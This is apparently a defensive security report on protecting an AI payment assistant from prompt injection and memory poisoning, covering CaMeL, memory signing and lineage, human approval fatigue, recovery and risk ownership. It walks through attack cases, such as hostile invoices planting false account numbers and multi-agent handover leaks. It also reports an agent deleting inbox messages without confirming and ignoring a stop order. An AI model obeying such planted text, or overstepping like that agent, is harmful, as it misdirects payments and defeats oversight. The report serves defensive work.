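The gap was wider when users let outside text decide what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. PIGuard then let through 54.2% of attacks on the same model, because an injection in a to-do list can look like an ordinary item. Progent, ROPE and a similar system called DRIFT let through at most 11% on every kind of task. For many of the open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data, so rewording the attack didn't help. A clerk's specific request, such as paying invoice 1182, is therefore easier to protect than an open-ended one, such as dealing with the inbox.

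Such rules depend on knowing what the user asked for, and Progent lost track of that after compaction.

### CaMeL, step by step

Many tasks require an AI system to both read untrusted text and take actions. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a design that keeps that text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after what he saw as two and a half years of alarmingly little progress. CaMeL builds on his earlier proposal to divide the work between two models.

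Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to find the due date in the latest email from a supplier called Northgate and send it to Priya in purchasing. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
email = find_latest_email(sender="Northgate")
due_date = quarantined_model("Find the due date", email)
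send_email(to="Priya", body=due_date)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program:

1. It fetches the email and records that the text came from outside the company.
2. It passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. If the email contains an order to forward the price list, this model can't carry it out.
3. It stores the model's answer as `due_date` and records that the value depends on Northgate's email. The planning model never sees the value.
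4. Before it sends anything, it checks the recipient and the content against the company's policies, using the recorded sources. The recipient came from the clerk, so a sensible policy allows the message.

The hostile email can't add a step to the program, but it can still make the quarantined model return a false date, or a sentence that asks Priya to phone a fraudster, and the program will deliver either one. Requiring the answer to be a valid date would stop the sentence but not the false date. If the clerk had asked the assistant to write to whoever the email named, the recipient would also have come from the email, and the policy could refuse to send company data to that person.

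### How CaMeL performs in tests

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a version of the AgentDojo benchmark in which one agent receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to specialised agents. There were 949 attack trials for each model and set-up. The tests left out the security policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

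| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average, the rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of the improvement came from the first two models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test can't show whether CaMeL protects it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still fool that model. Ma and colleagues used adaptive attacks on other models and found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested.

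All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contains a planted instruction to email the same data to an outside address. The first two agents treat the database text as untrusted, and their plans don't change. But the coordinating agent then includes the summary in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent's planning model treats the whole message as its user's request and adds the email to its program. The data is leaked even though each agent follows CaMeL's rules.

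Coding agents make this mistake when they return a summary to the conversation as the user's words. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that it can happen in any such system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted text, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass results to each other. Their remedy gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the software refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. After that change, no attack succeeded in the same tests.

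### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL protects the plan but does not check whether the data is true. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested forged data, such as text that imitates the separators between fields so that a model extracts the wrong value. These attacks succeeded in 49.1% of trials without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL but no policies, and 23.1% with CaMeL and its normal policies. A stricter version, which also tracks how untrusted values influence the program's choices, stopped them all. But someone has to write the policies, and a complete set is much harder to write for a real company than for a benchmark.

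Users sometimes also ask the agent to obey outside text. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without policies, two attacks succeeded on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model had written a program that could carry out whichever tool instruction the file contained, so the file's author could choose what the agent did. The original CaMeL evaluation also recorded two successful attacks. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document. CaMeL's designers did not aim to stop this kind of attack. The benchmark counted the other as a success only because the agent had quoted a hotel review word for word.

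*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three more gaps for companies. CaMeL treats the user's first request as trusted, so an employee who pastes in hostile text gives it the employee's authority. The final output can contain text an attacker has manipulated. Information can also leak through side channels, which are indirect signs such as how long a program takes to run.

### Six simpler patterns

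Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for agents with a limited job. CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

| Pattern | The limit | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if the attacker can write the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the details of those actions, such as an email's wording |
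| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles outside text only as named variables | Corrupt the contents of a variable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before the software touches any outside text | Corrupt the data that passes through the program |
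| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the lookup that comes before the deletion |

The map-reduce pattern would suit part of the wholesaler's work. In the paper's example, an agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to accounting. One copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but the attacker could also have got a file included by sending a real invoice.

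A fixed plan protects less than it seems to if the permitted actions are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant whose plan contains only commands to find and move files. An attacker could still use an injection to control which files the assistant moves, and have it put confidential ones on a public network drive.

Each pattern gives up some flexibility. An action selector can't handle requests its developers didn't foresee, and an agent with a fixed plan struggles when the next step depends on what it finds. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little by planning ahead, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on a stranger's message.

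### When people approve without reading

Requiring a person to approve each risky action is a firm limit only if software enforces the pause. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

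Even an enforced pause works only if the person reads the request. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected commands while working on coding tasks. Once in each session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests.

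Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But fatigue would produce the decline during a session, which the low stakes don't explain.

Participants in Yan's study did better. The study gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who reviewed each action individually let through 96 of the 238 excessive actions they saw, or 40%. The agent overstepped without any attacker involved, but the reviewer's job was similar. More than a third of the actions were bad and the session was short, which probably kept people alert. A clerk who sees one fraudulent draft among several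 hundred genuine ones is in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

Letting people set rules in advance didn't help. Another group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than the people who decided on each action individually.

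The information in an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned approval off, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information. Approval prompts usually show the command but not what it will do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends telling people whether they can undo an action.

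Sending a reviewer more requests can therefore reduce protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500. By the three-hundredth request, the second reviewer is likely to approve a malicious action out of habit. The wholesaler could let software approve payments that match the purchase order and an established account. The clerk would then review only the exceptions, with the old and new account numbers side by side. Even a careful reader would miss some attacks, because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, an injection could hide stolen data in an outgoing email as characters that don't appear on the screen.

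Anthropic's automated check rejected 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. But the check relies on a classifier, so it is not a deterministic control. Outside testers from Apollo Research found weaknesses in the check, and Anthropic's fixes cut its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

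### Logs and refused calls

An attacker working on the real assistant will probably make mistakes, and the limits described above record them. Suppose a hostile email makes the assistant try to write to an unknown address, and the software refuses. Two days later, a reworded email from the same sender makes it try to attach the price list to a permitted reply. Neither attempt does any harm, but together they suggest that someone is refining an attack. This is why David C advises watching failed tool calls. He also suggests logging the model's full input and output.

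The full input matters because a record of the failed call alone doesn't show which email caused it. TechTarget recommends logs that can reconstruct the whole sequence, including the prompt version and the passages the system retrieved. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, described in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), 84% claimed to see how AI accessed their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took.

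Refusals also happen in ordinary work. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions included an action that the automated check refused. At the same rate, if the wholesaler ran 1,000 sessions a month, about 100 would contain a refusal, and most of those refusals would probably be harmless. If each one triggered an alert, people would soon ignore the alerts, like other prompts. Repeated refusals linked to the same sender, or attempts at something the assistant has no reason to do, are better signals. Claude Code has a simple version of this rule, and returns to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

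Stopping an attack this early keeps attackers from getting deeper and reduces the cost of recovery, as Tim Rains, CISO of the home security company ADT, says in Okta's *ADT CISO Tim Rains on why AI agent access is crucial*.

### What the limits cost in usefulness

*CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) reports that security leaders are struggling to rein in over-privileged agents. Test results show that restricting agents can make them less useful. On a benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data between agents reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.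 Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen, so developers must first document exactly what every tool returns.

Policies can reduce usefulness more than the separation itself does. In the rerun reported in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL blocked every attack once its policies were on, but its usefulness fell sharply.

Not all firm limits disrupt work this much. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent and ROPE lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points, while DRIFT cut it from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, reduced it by between a quarter and a half on every model and gave weaker protection against adaptive attacks. Companies that choose filters to avoid disrupting work may therefore disrupt it more.

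The first burden companies notice is deciding what an agent may do. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, most agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the lowest share of any option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio blames a reluctance to disrupt useful workflows. He told Help Net Security that organisations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes." The wholesaler can avoid most of the work of setting limits by writing its payment rules before launch, while the assistant still has only one job.

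## How can stored memory be protected, and cleaned after an attack?

Payment rules limit what a poisoned memory can do to the wholesaler, but the memory stays in storage and can influence any task those rules don't cover. The company can also intervene when the assistant saves an entry, while the entry is in storage, when a later task retrieves it, and between tasks. Researchers have tested some of these controls, mostly in small or simulated settings, but there is less evidence on how to clean up after an attack.

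### Deciding what the assistant may save

The simplest protection is to save less. *When Agents Remember Too Much* notes that agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running the same OpenAI model on default settings. On average, OpenClaw saved the attacker's content in 34.25% of cases and HERMES, which has looser rules about what to keep, in 66.67%. HERMES also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. On average, an estimated 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES were both saved and influenced a later session. These estimates multiply the save rate for each kind of attack by the share of saved entries that influenced a later session.

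A stricter rule would stop the assistant from saving anything in a session that has read untrusted content, unless a person confirms the entry. Nearly every session at the wholesaler reads supplier email, so most entries would need confirmation. Ordinary software should make the request and show the exact entry and its source, because a "yes" typed in conversation is easy to exploit. Dash and colleagues tested an attack that tells the agent to save something the next time the user agrees to anything. It got into OpenClaw's memory in 67.89% of cases, compared with 18.25% for an explicit command to remember. Even a well-designed request gives no protection if people approve it without reading, so the assistant should ask rarely.

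The wholesaler's assistant doesn't need to edit its own instruction files, so they can be read-only. They should belong to an account the assistant can't use, since a script running with the owner's permissions could make them writable again. This advice is based on how operating systems enforce file permissions rather than on experiments with agents.

### Screening text before it reaches memory

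A company's prompt injection filter may not keep hostile text out of memory. Dash and colleagues tested four existing defences on attacks with recognisable patterns, such as commands to remember something, and on attacks that look like ordinary facts or records of past work. One attack of the second kind is a network guide that gives the attacker's address as the place where staff normally re-enter their passwords, and it contains no command.

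| Defence | Attacks with recognisable patterns caught | Attacks that look ordinary caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its filter, did best but still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks. Adapting it to memory poisoning brought no improvement. Retraining PIGuard raised its detection of ordinary-looking attacks to 46.66%, but it then caught slightly fewer of the other attacks and flagged 5.33% of harmless inputs.

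Pulipaka and colleagues tried adding a plain instruction to the system prompt that told the model not to save memories from outside content. Its effect depended almost entirely on the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cut the share of false memories about the user that the assistant saved from 88.6% to zero, but with GPT-5.4 the share fell only from 99.4% to 96.8%. The researchers then had a language model refine the instruction against attacks, and separately combined the plain instruction with tags around outside text. The table gives the share of false memories saved, first under the original attack and then under one revised with knowledge of the defence.

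| Model | No defence | Refined instruction (original / revised attack) | Plain instruction and tags (original / revised attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
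| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

Neither defence worked on every model, but for five of the six, the better of the two kept the rate at or below 3% even under the revised attack. Both are cheap, and the refined instruction didn't stop models from saving memories when a user directly asked. But a company has to test them on its own model, and again when it changes models. The revised attack was sometimes weaker than the original, so a more persistent attacker might well do better than these figures suggest.

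The researchers also trained small classifiers on models' internal activity. These classifiers were good at separating poisoned documents from clean ones, even with as few as 125 training examples. This approach requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted commercial model don't usually have.

### Signing, separating and expiring stored entries

Each entry should include a record of who wrote it and what text it came from, which software can protect with a signature. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) describes a server that uses a secret key to compute a tag for each entry it saves, and a retrieval system that ignores any entry without a valid tag. An attacker who breaks into the database can then add entries but can't get the assistant to read them. In tests on questions about an invented company's policies, signing cut the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero.

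Signing doesn't help against an email that the assistant reads and saves itself, because the server signs that entry like any other. Planted entries with valid signatures still succeeded 93–100% of the time. SMSR therefore adds a vote. It retrieves 20 entries, draws five of them at random and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times. Another model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label decides which answer the user gets. If one of the 20 entries is poisoned, each draw has a 25% chance of including it. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is

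10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

Attacks succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which wrote the poisoned entries itself. The vote cut the attack success rate in that test from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker plants more entries. With three poisoned entries among the 20, the upper limit rises to 68.4%. In a store with only ten genuine entries, attacks succeeded in 37.8% of trials with one planted entry and 92.7% with three. An attacker who can send the wholesaler one email can usually send three. The full system also answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly instead of 90%, and it needs ten model calls per question instead of one. Sharma recommends changing the secret key every 30 to 90 days, which makes all earlier memories unusable. The test scenarios specified the right answer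 and the attacker's answer in advance, whereas a company's labelling model would usually have neither.

Separating memories limits how far a poisoned entry can spread. Lin and colleagues describe tests with simulated users in which a shared store returned one user's memories to another. Separate stores prevented this, as did filtering entries by owner or checking ownership after the search. Those tests concerned privacy, but the same separation should also keep a poisoned entry from reaching other users. Besides giving each clerk a separate memory, the wholesaler could separate memories by supplier, so that an entry based on Northgate's email loads only for work on Northgate's account.

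An expiry date reduces the number of later tasks that a poisoned entry can affect. The period should run from the day the outside text arrived, and anything derived from that text should expire on the same date. Lin and colleagues warn that systems which keep the most often or most recently used entries may preserve hostile ones and discard genuine ones. They also describe an attack called Zombie Agents, in which later memory updates renew the planted text. How long entries last is a business judgement, based on how often suppliers' arrangements change.

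### Stopping outside text from authorising actions

Most of the assistant's useful memories about suppliers came from the suppliers themselves, so the wholesaler can't discard every memory from an outside source. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which giving untrusted sources a lower rank improved accuracy under attack but could also exclude genuine evidence. A more useful rule lets the assistant recall memories from outside sources but not use them to justify a sensitive action.

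Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, built a system that enforces this rule. Each entry has a signature, a trust level and a list of its parents, which are the entries that were in the context window when the model wrote it. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new entry. Trust levels run from 0 for the user's own words to 3 for outside text, and a new entry c gets

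trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with weight above τ,

where τ is a threshold the company chooses. If the assistant summarises a supplier's email and later turns the summary into a rule about payments, the email's label passes to the summary and then to the rule. When the assistant proposes a payment, ordinary software checks where the payee came from. If it came from an outside source, the software can refuse, ask a person, or substitute the payee on a trusted bill.

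In a scripted test of three attacks, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. The test used no language model, so it confirms that the rules work as designed but doesn't estimate a success rate. In a small live test with OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex, the model made the forbidden tool call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence. With MemLineage it made none, though with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16%. In six banking tests with an agent set up to trust tool output, all six attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it. The agent also completed four of the users' six tasks when the software could substitute a trusted payee, compared with two without the defence.

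The researchers compared MemLineage with cruder rules. Withholding all memory also stopped the three scripted attacks, but it blocked all four ordinary uses of memory that MemLineage allowed. In 13 cases that mixed trusted and untrusted information, a rule that refused whenever anything untrusted was present allowed none of the intended actions to be completed. Checking the source of each value allowed nine and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied. The checks take less than a millisecond.

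The main weakness is in the record of parents. By default, MemLineage treats an entry as trusted if none of its parents has a weight above the threshold, τ. With τ at 0.3, an attacker who lowers the email's weight to 0.2 can get the resulting entry trusted. A long chain of summaries can have the same effect. If the first weight is 0.9 and each later one is 30% lower, the fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. A stricter setting refuses any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parent, even a reminder that the user saved directly. The stricter setting is the better choice for a payment assistant, because a mistaken refusal delays a clerk by a few minutes, while a mistaken payment may be hard to recover.

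### Starting a fresh session

Ending the session after the assistant reads untrusted content is sensible, but it doesn't clear persistent memory. Dash and colleagues note that some agents save a summary to memory when a session ends, so closing the session can store the attack. HERMES would then load the attack into the next session. The wholesaler should therefore close such sessions without saving, and pass on only values that ordinary software can check, such as an invoice number and an amount.

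Some tasks can't be divided like this because the assistant has to keep reading outside text while it works. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ShadowMem for these tasks. A small model keeps separate notes on what the user wants and on anything suspicious, then uses them to approve or block each action. One attack, which planted instructions over several steps, succeeded 92.9–98.2% of the time against three older models. ShadowMem reduced that success rate to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by less than three percentage points.

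Attackers can also try to influence the notes themselves. In another test, a malicious user led the agent through a series of harmless-looking steps, and ShadowMem held the attack's success rate to 8.3%. The rate rose to 25.0% when the attacker could read the notes and had GPT-5.5 rewrite the requests. One successful request gave an innocent explanation in advance for everything the notes would record. The study doesn't cover memory poisoning, so its results don't show that ShadowMem would catch an instruction the assistant had saved a month earlier.

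### Recovering from a poisoned memory

Suppose a supplier reports three unpaid invoices, and the wholesaler finds that its assistant has been drafting payments to a stranger's account. The response would be:

1. Freeze writes to memory and stop the assistant from acting.
2. Find the text that planted the false account number.
3. List every entry, summary and file derived from it.
4. Restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the memory from before that text arrived.
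5. Review everything the assistant has done since then.
6. Revoke any credentials the assistant may have exposed.

If the logs suggest that a password or access token has leaked, the company should revoke it first, because the thief can use it without the assistant. Researchers have tested methods for tracing poisoned text, removing memory entries derived from it and restoring memory from snapshots. The advice to freeze writes to memory, review past actions and revoke credentials comes from ordinary incident response.

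The freeze has to cover more than the memory tool. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment on agents whose system prompts gave them harmful goals. When the researchers disabled the memory interface, some of the agents passed those goals to later agents through shared files.

Deleting the original email isn't enough, because the assistant is already working from its own saved copy. The wholesaler should still delete the email, or the assistant may read it and save the false number again. Other copies can remain in summaries, in search indexes and, as happened in *MemoryDojo*, in new entries the assistant wrote after obeying the first one.

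Lin and colleagues studied agents that learn new skills from old ones. They found that removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. The experiment relied on knowing exactly which skills were derived from the harmful ones, and a company can know this only if its software recorded the links from the start.

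Using recorded links to delete memories can also remove too much. In a test of a system called LinEra, deleting 1% of the original conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the system had summarised whole sessions at once, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. Having the assistant summarise in small pieces would therefore help a company remove one bad email without losing most of the assistant's memory.

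Restoring a snapshot removes the need to find every entry derived from the malicious one, but it also discards genuine memories saved since. The snapshot must date from before the hostile email arrived, which may be weeks before the first wrong payment. Lin and colleagues describe a tool called ChronoMem that restores whole snapshots but does not reverse effects outside the memory, so someone still has to recover the payments and correct any supplier records the assistant changed. A snapshot can also bring back personal data that the company has since deleted at someone's request, so the company has to repeat those deletions. A more selective method keeps valid entries and repairs only the affected steps, but some faults came back in tests.

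Someone has to be responsible for this work before an attack happens. Claude Opus 4.7 identified planted instructions as suspicious but usually left them in the files for the next session, and a clerk who sees such a warning may close the window and carry on. The wholesaler could send every warning to a named person in the security team who has permission to edit the assistant's memory and must record what they removed. That person also needs to check that the removal worked. Lin and colleagues point out that information can remain in storage after ordinary searches stop finding it, so a correct answer from the assistant about the supplier's bank account doesn't prove that the false number is gone.

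## Who answers for the remaining risk, and when should a deployment be refused?

Before launch, someone at the wholesaler has to decide whether the risk that remains with all the controls in place is acceptable. That decision needs an owner, a written record and an expiry date.

### Who signs?

David C says the people who own the risk need to know that some risk of prompt injection will remain whatever product they buy, but he doesn't say who those people should be. ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, sets out the usual corporate arrangement, in which a "risk owner" approves the plan for treating a risk and accepts the risk that remains. The owner should be someone who would bear the loss and has the authority to stop the activity.

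At the wholesaler, the finance director probably answers for the remaining risk. The CISO assesses the risk, arranges the tests and recommends a decision, but finance owns the money and the payment process. If the CISO signed alone, finance would save time while the security team took the blame for any incident, so finance would have little reason to turn down extra permissions for the assistant.

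The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. In one of their examples, several agents approve payments together. When a payment is wrong, the error may have come from planning, retrieval or execution, and fragmented logs may not show which. If the company has already named an owner for the outcome, that owner can act before investigators agree on the cause.

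### What is the owner accepting?

Nobody can reliably estimate how often criminals will attack the assistant, so the record should begin with the largest loss one attack could cause. Suppose the clerk's approval is the only check on who gets paid, and no payment may exceed $20,000. The wholesaler has 50 suppliers, pays each at most three times a month, and compares its accounts with their statements at the end of the month.

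| Version of the assistant | Payments one hostile email could misdirect before the monthly check | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| No persistent memory | 1 | $20,000 |
| Separate memory for each supplier | 3 | $60,000 |
| One memory for all suppliers | 150 | $3 million |

These are upper limits because they assume the clerk misses every wrong account number and no supplier complains before the end of the month. But a finance director who is authorized to accept a $60,000 risk may not be authorized to accept one of $3 million, so the choice of memory settings can determine who has to sign. If software allows payments only to accounts on a list that the assistant can't edit, the worst outcome is an early or excessive payment to a genuine supplier, which the wholesaler can usually get back.

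The record should then list the controls the figure depends on, who tested them, and which version of the model they were tested on. Any attack success rate should include the number of attempts. The record should also cover harm that doesn't involve a payment, such as contract prices sent to a competitor, and name the person who can switch the assistant off. A year later, nobody could tell whether an entry that reads only "prompt injection: medium, accepted" still applied.

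Much of this follows EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI (2025), first published in April 2025 as TS 104 223. It requires a company to document the business need, the security risks and the planned mitigations when deciding whether to create an AI system. The company must also test the system before deployment and plan for incidents and recovery. If it counts human oversight as a control, it must build technical measures to support that oversight, such as the side-by-side view of account numbers for the wholesaler's clerk.

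### What should reopen the decision?

In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example, a company checked an agent's permissions only at first deployment. Other agents then came to rely on its output, and nobody reconsidered the original decision. Any acceptance of the remaining risk should therefore expire on a fixed date, or earlier if certain things change.

| Change | Question to ask again |
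|---|---|
| A new tool or a wider permission | What could an attacker do with direct access to it? |
| A new source of content, such as a chat channel | Who can write there? |
| Memory turned on, shared more widely or kept for longer | How many later payments could one email affect? |
| A new version of the model | Do the earlier test results still hold? |
| Repeated refused actions linked to one sender | Is someone refining an attack? |
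| A clerk who approves every draft within seconds | Is the approval still a control? |

ETSI requires companies to address any security risks that arise when they add or update a setting or configuration option. Turning on memory changes a setting, so it calls for a review under the ETSI standard, although OpenAI's checklist omits it.

A supplier may make some of these changes without asking the customer. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. It also recommends that they help customers evaluate changes, for example by offering preview access or letting customers choose which version their software uses. Because these are only recommendations, the wholesaler needs them written into its contract.

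A review can also reduce what an agent may do. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends continuously evaluating agents to decide when to expand or roll back their scope, and automatically limiting their permissions if they behave unexpectedly.

### What do the standards and official guidance cover?

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) says the edition draws on research from thousands of real incidents, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that few recorded incidents involve prompt injection. Its first place therefore seems to reflect how dangerous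 practitioners think the attack is more than how often it is recorded. A CISO shouldn't present the ranking to a board as evidence of frequency.

OWASP (2025) released a separate list of risks for agents on 9 December 2025. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the first entry is goal hijacking, in which malicious content changes what an agent is trying to do, and the sixth is memory and context poisoning. At the wholesaler, an email that redirects the payment being drafted is goal hijacking, while an email that plants a false account number for next month is memory poisoning. A company that tests only single sessions has therefore covered goal hijacking but not memory poisoning.

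The MITRE ATLAS catalogue similarly has separate entries for prompt injection and for poisoning an agent's context, and the second entry distinguishes poisoned memory from a poisoned conversation. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both OWASP and ATLAS for threat modelling, but warns that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 language-model list may miss some attacks unique to agents.

The ETSI standard doesn't explicitly cover memory poisoning either. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection as a risk, but the standard defines data poisoning as the corruption of training data, and none of its provisions mentions an agent's memory. A company that follows the standard has to add memory poisoning to its threat model itself. The standard does state that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite controls. National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to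 adopt it, but adoption doesn't by itself make it law.

The strictest advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners (CISA, 2026; NSA, 2026), is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under the guidance, system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, based on each action's potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

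Companies also often cite the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Critics object that neither contains technical controls for agents. A company could follow both and still let its assistant edit bank details. Defenders reply that both were written for governance. NIST's framework organises the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and ISO/IEC 42001 covers policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews. Following them can lead the wholesaler to name a risk owner, but its developers will need other guidance on how to restrict a payee.

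That reply is fair, but it means a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence of how the supplier manages AI, not of whether its assistant resists malicious instructions hidden in an invoice. The Five Eyes agencies describe the relevant standards for agents as immature. In September 2026, OWASP announced a control standard for agents that may fill part of the gap.

### Who pays when a supplier's assistant is hijacked?

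Suppose the wholesaler buys its assistant as a service from a vendor, and a hostile invoice leads to a payment to a thief. The wholesaler, the vendor and the model's developer could each argue that another should bear the loss. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Old Policies for New Technology*, says that dividing responsibility between a vendor and its business customer is often harder with agents than in ordinary disputes over professional errors.

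In the best-known ruling, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. The decision suggests that a company can't disown what its assistant tells a customer. But it settles only part of the question, because no attacker was involved and the tribunal didn't have to divide the loss between the airline and a technology supplier. Ropes & Gray cites no ruling on a hijacked assistant, so the wholesaler should plan for the possibility of bearing the whole loss.

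Standard contracts offer limited help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise in their terms to cover certain claims against a customer. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), these indemnities help mainly with the cost of defending claims about intellectual property and model output. Leung and colleagues explain that the indemnities are narrow because providers won't accept open-ended liability for whatever customers build.

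ETSI requires developers to tell the companies that run their systems about threats the developers can't resolve. Such a warning helps the wholesaler protect itself, but a vendor could later use it to argue that the wholesaler knew the risk and chose to give the assistant access to payments anyway.

A vendor is unlikely to promise that no injection will succeed. It might accept liability if a specific limit fails, such as a rule that payments go only to accounts on record, because both sides can test that rule. The wholesaler should also ask for notice before the vendor changes memory settings, access to full logs, and help during an incident. ETSI recommends agreeing on incident support in the contract.

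### Would insurance cover the loss?

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations.

| Public position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
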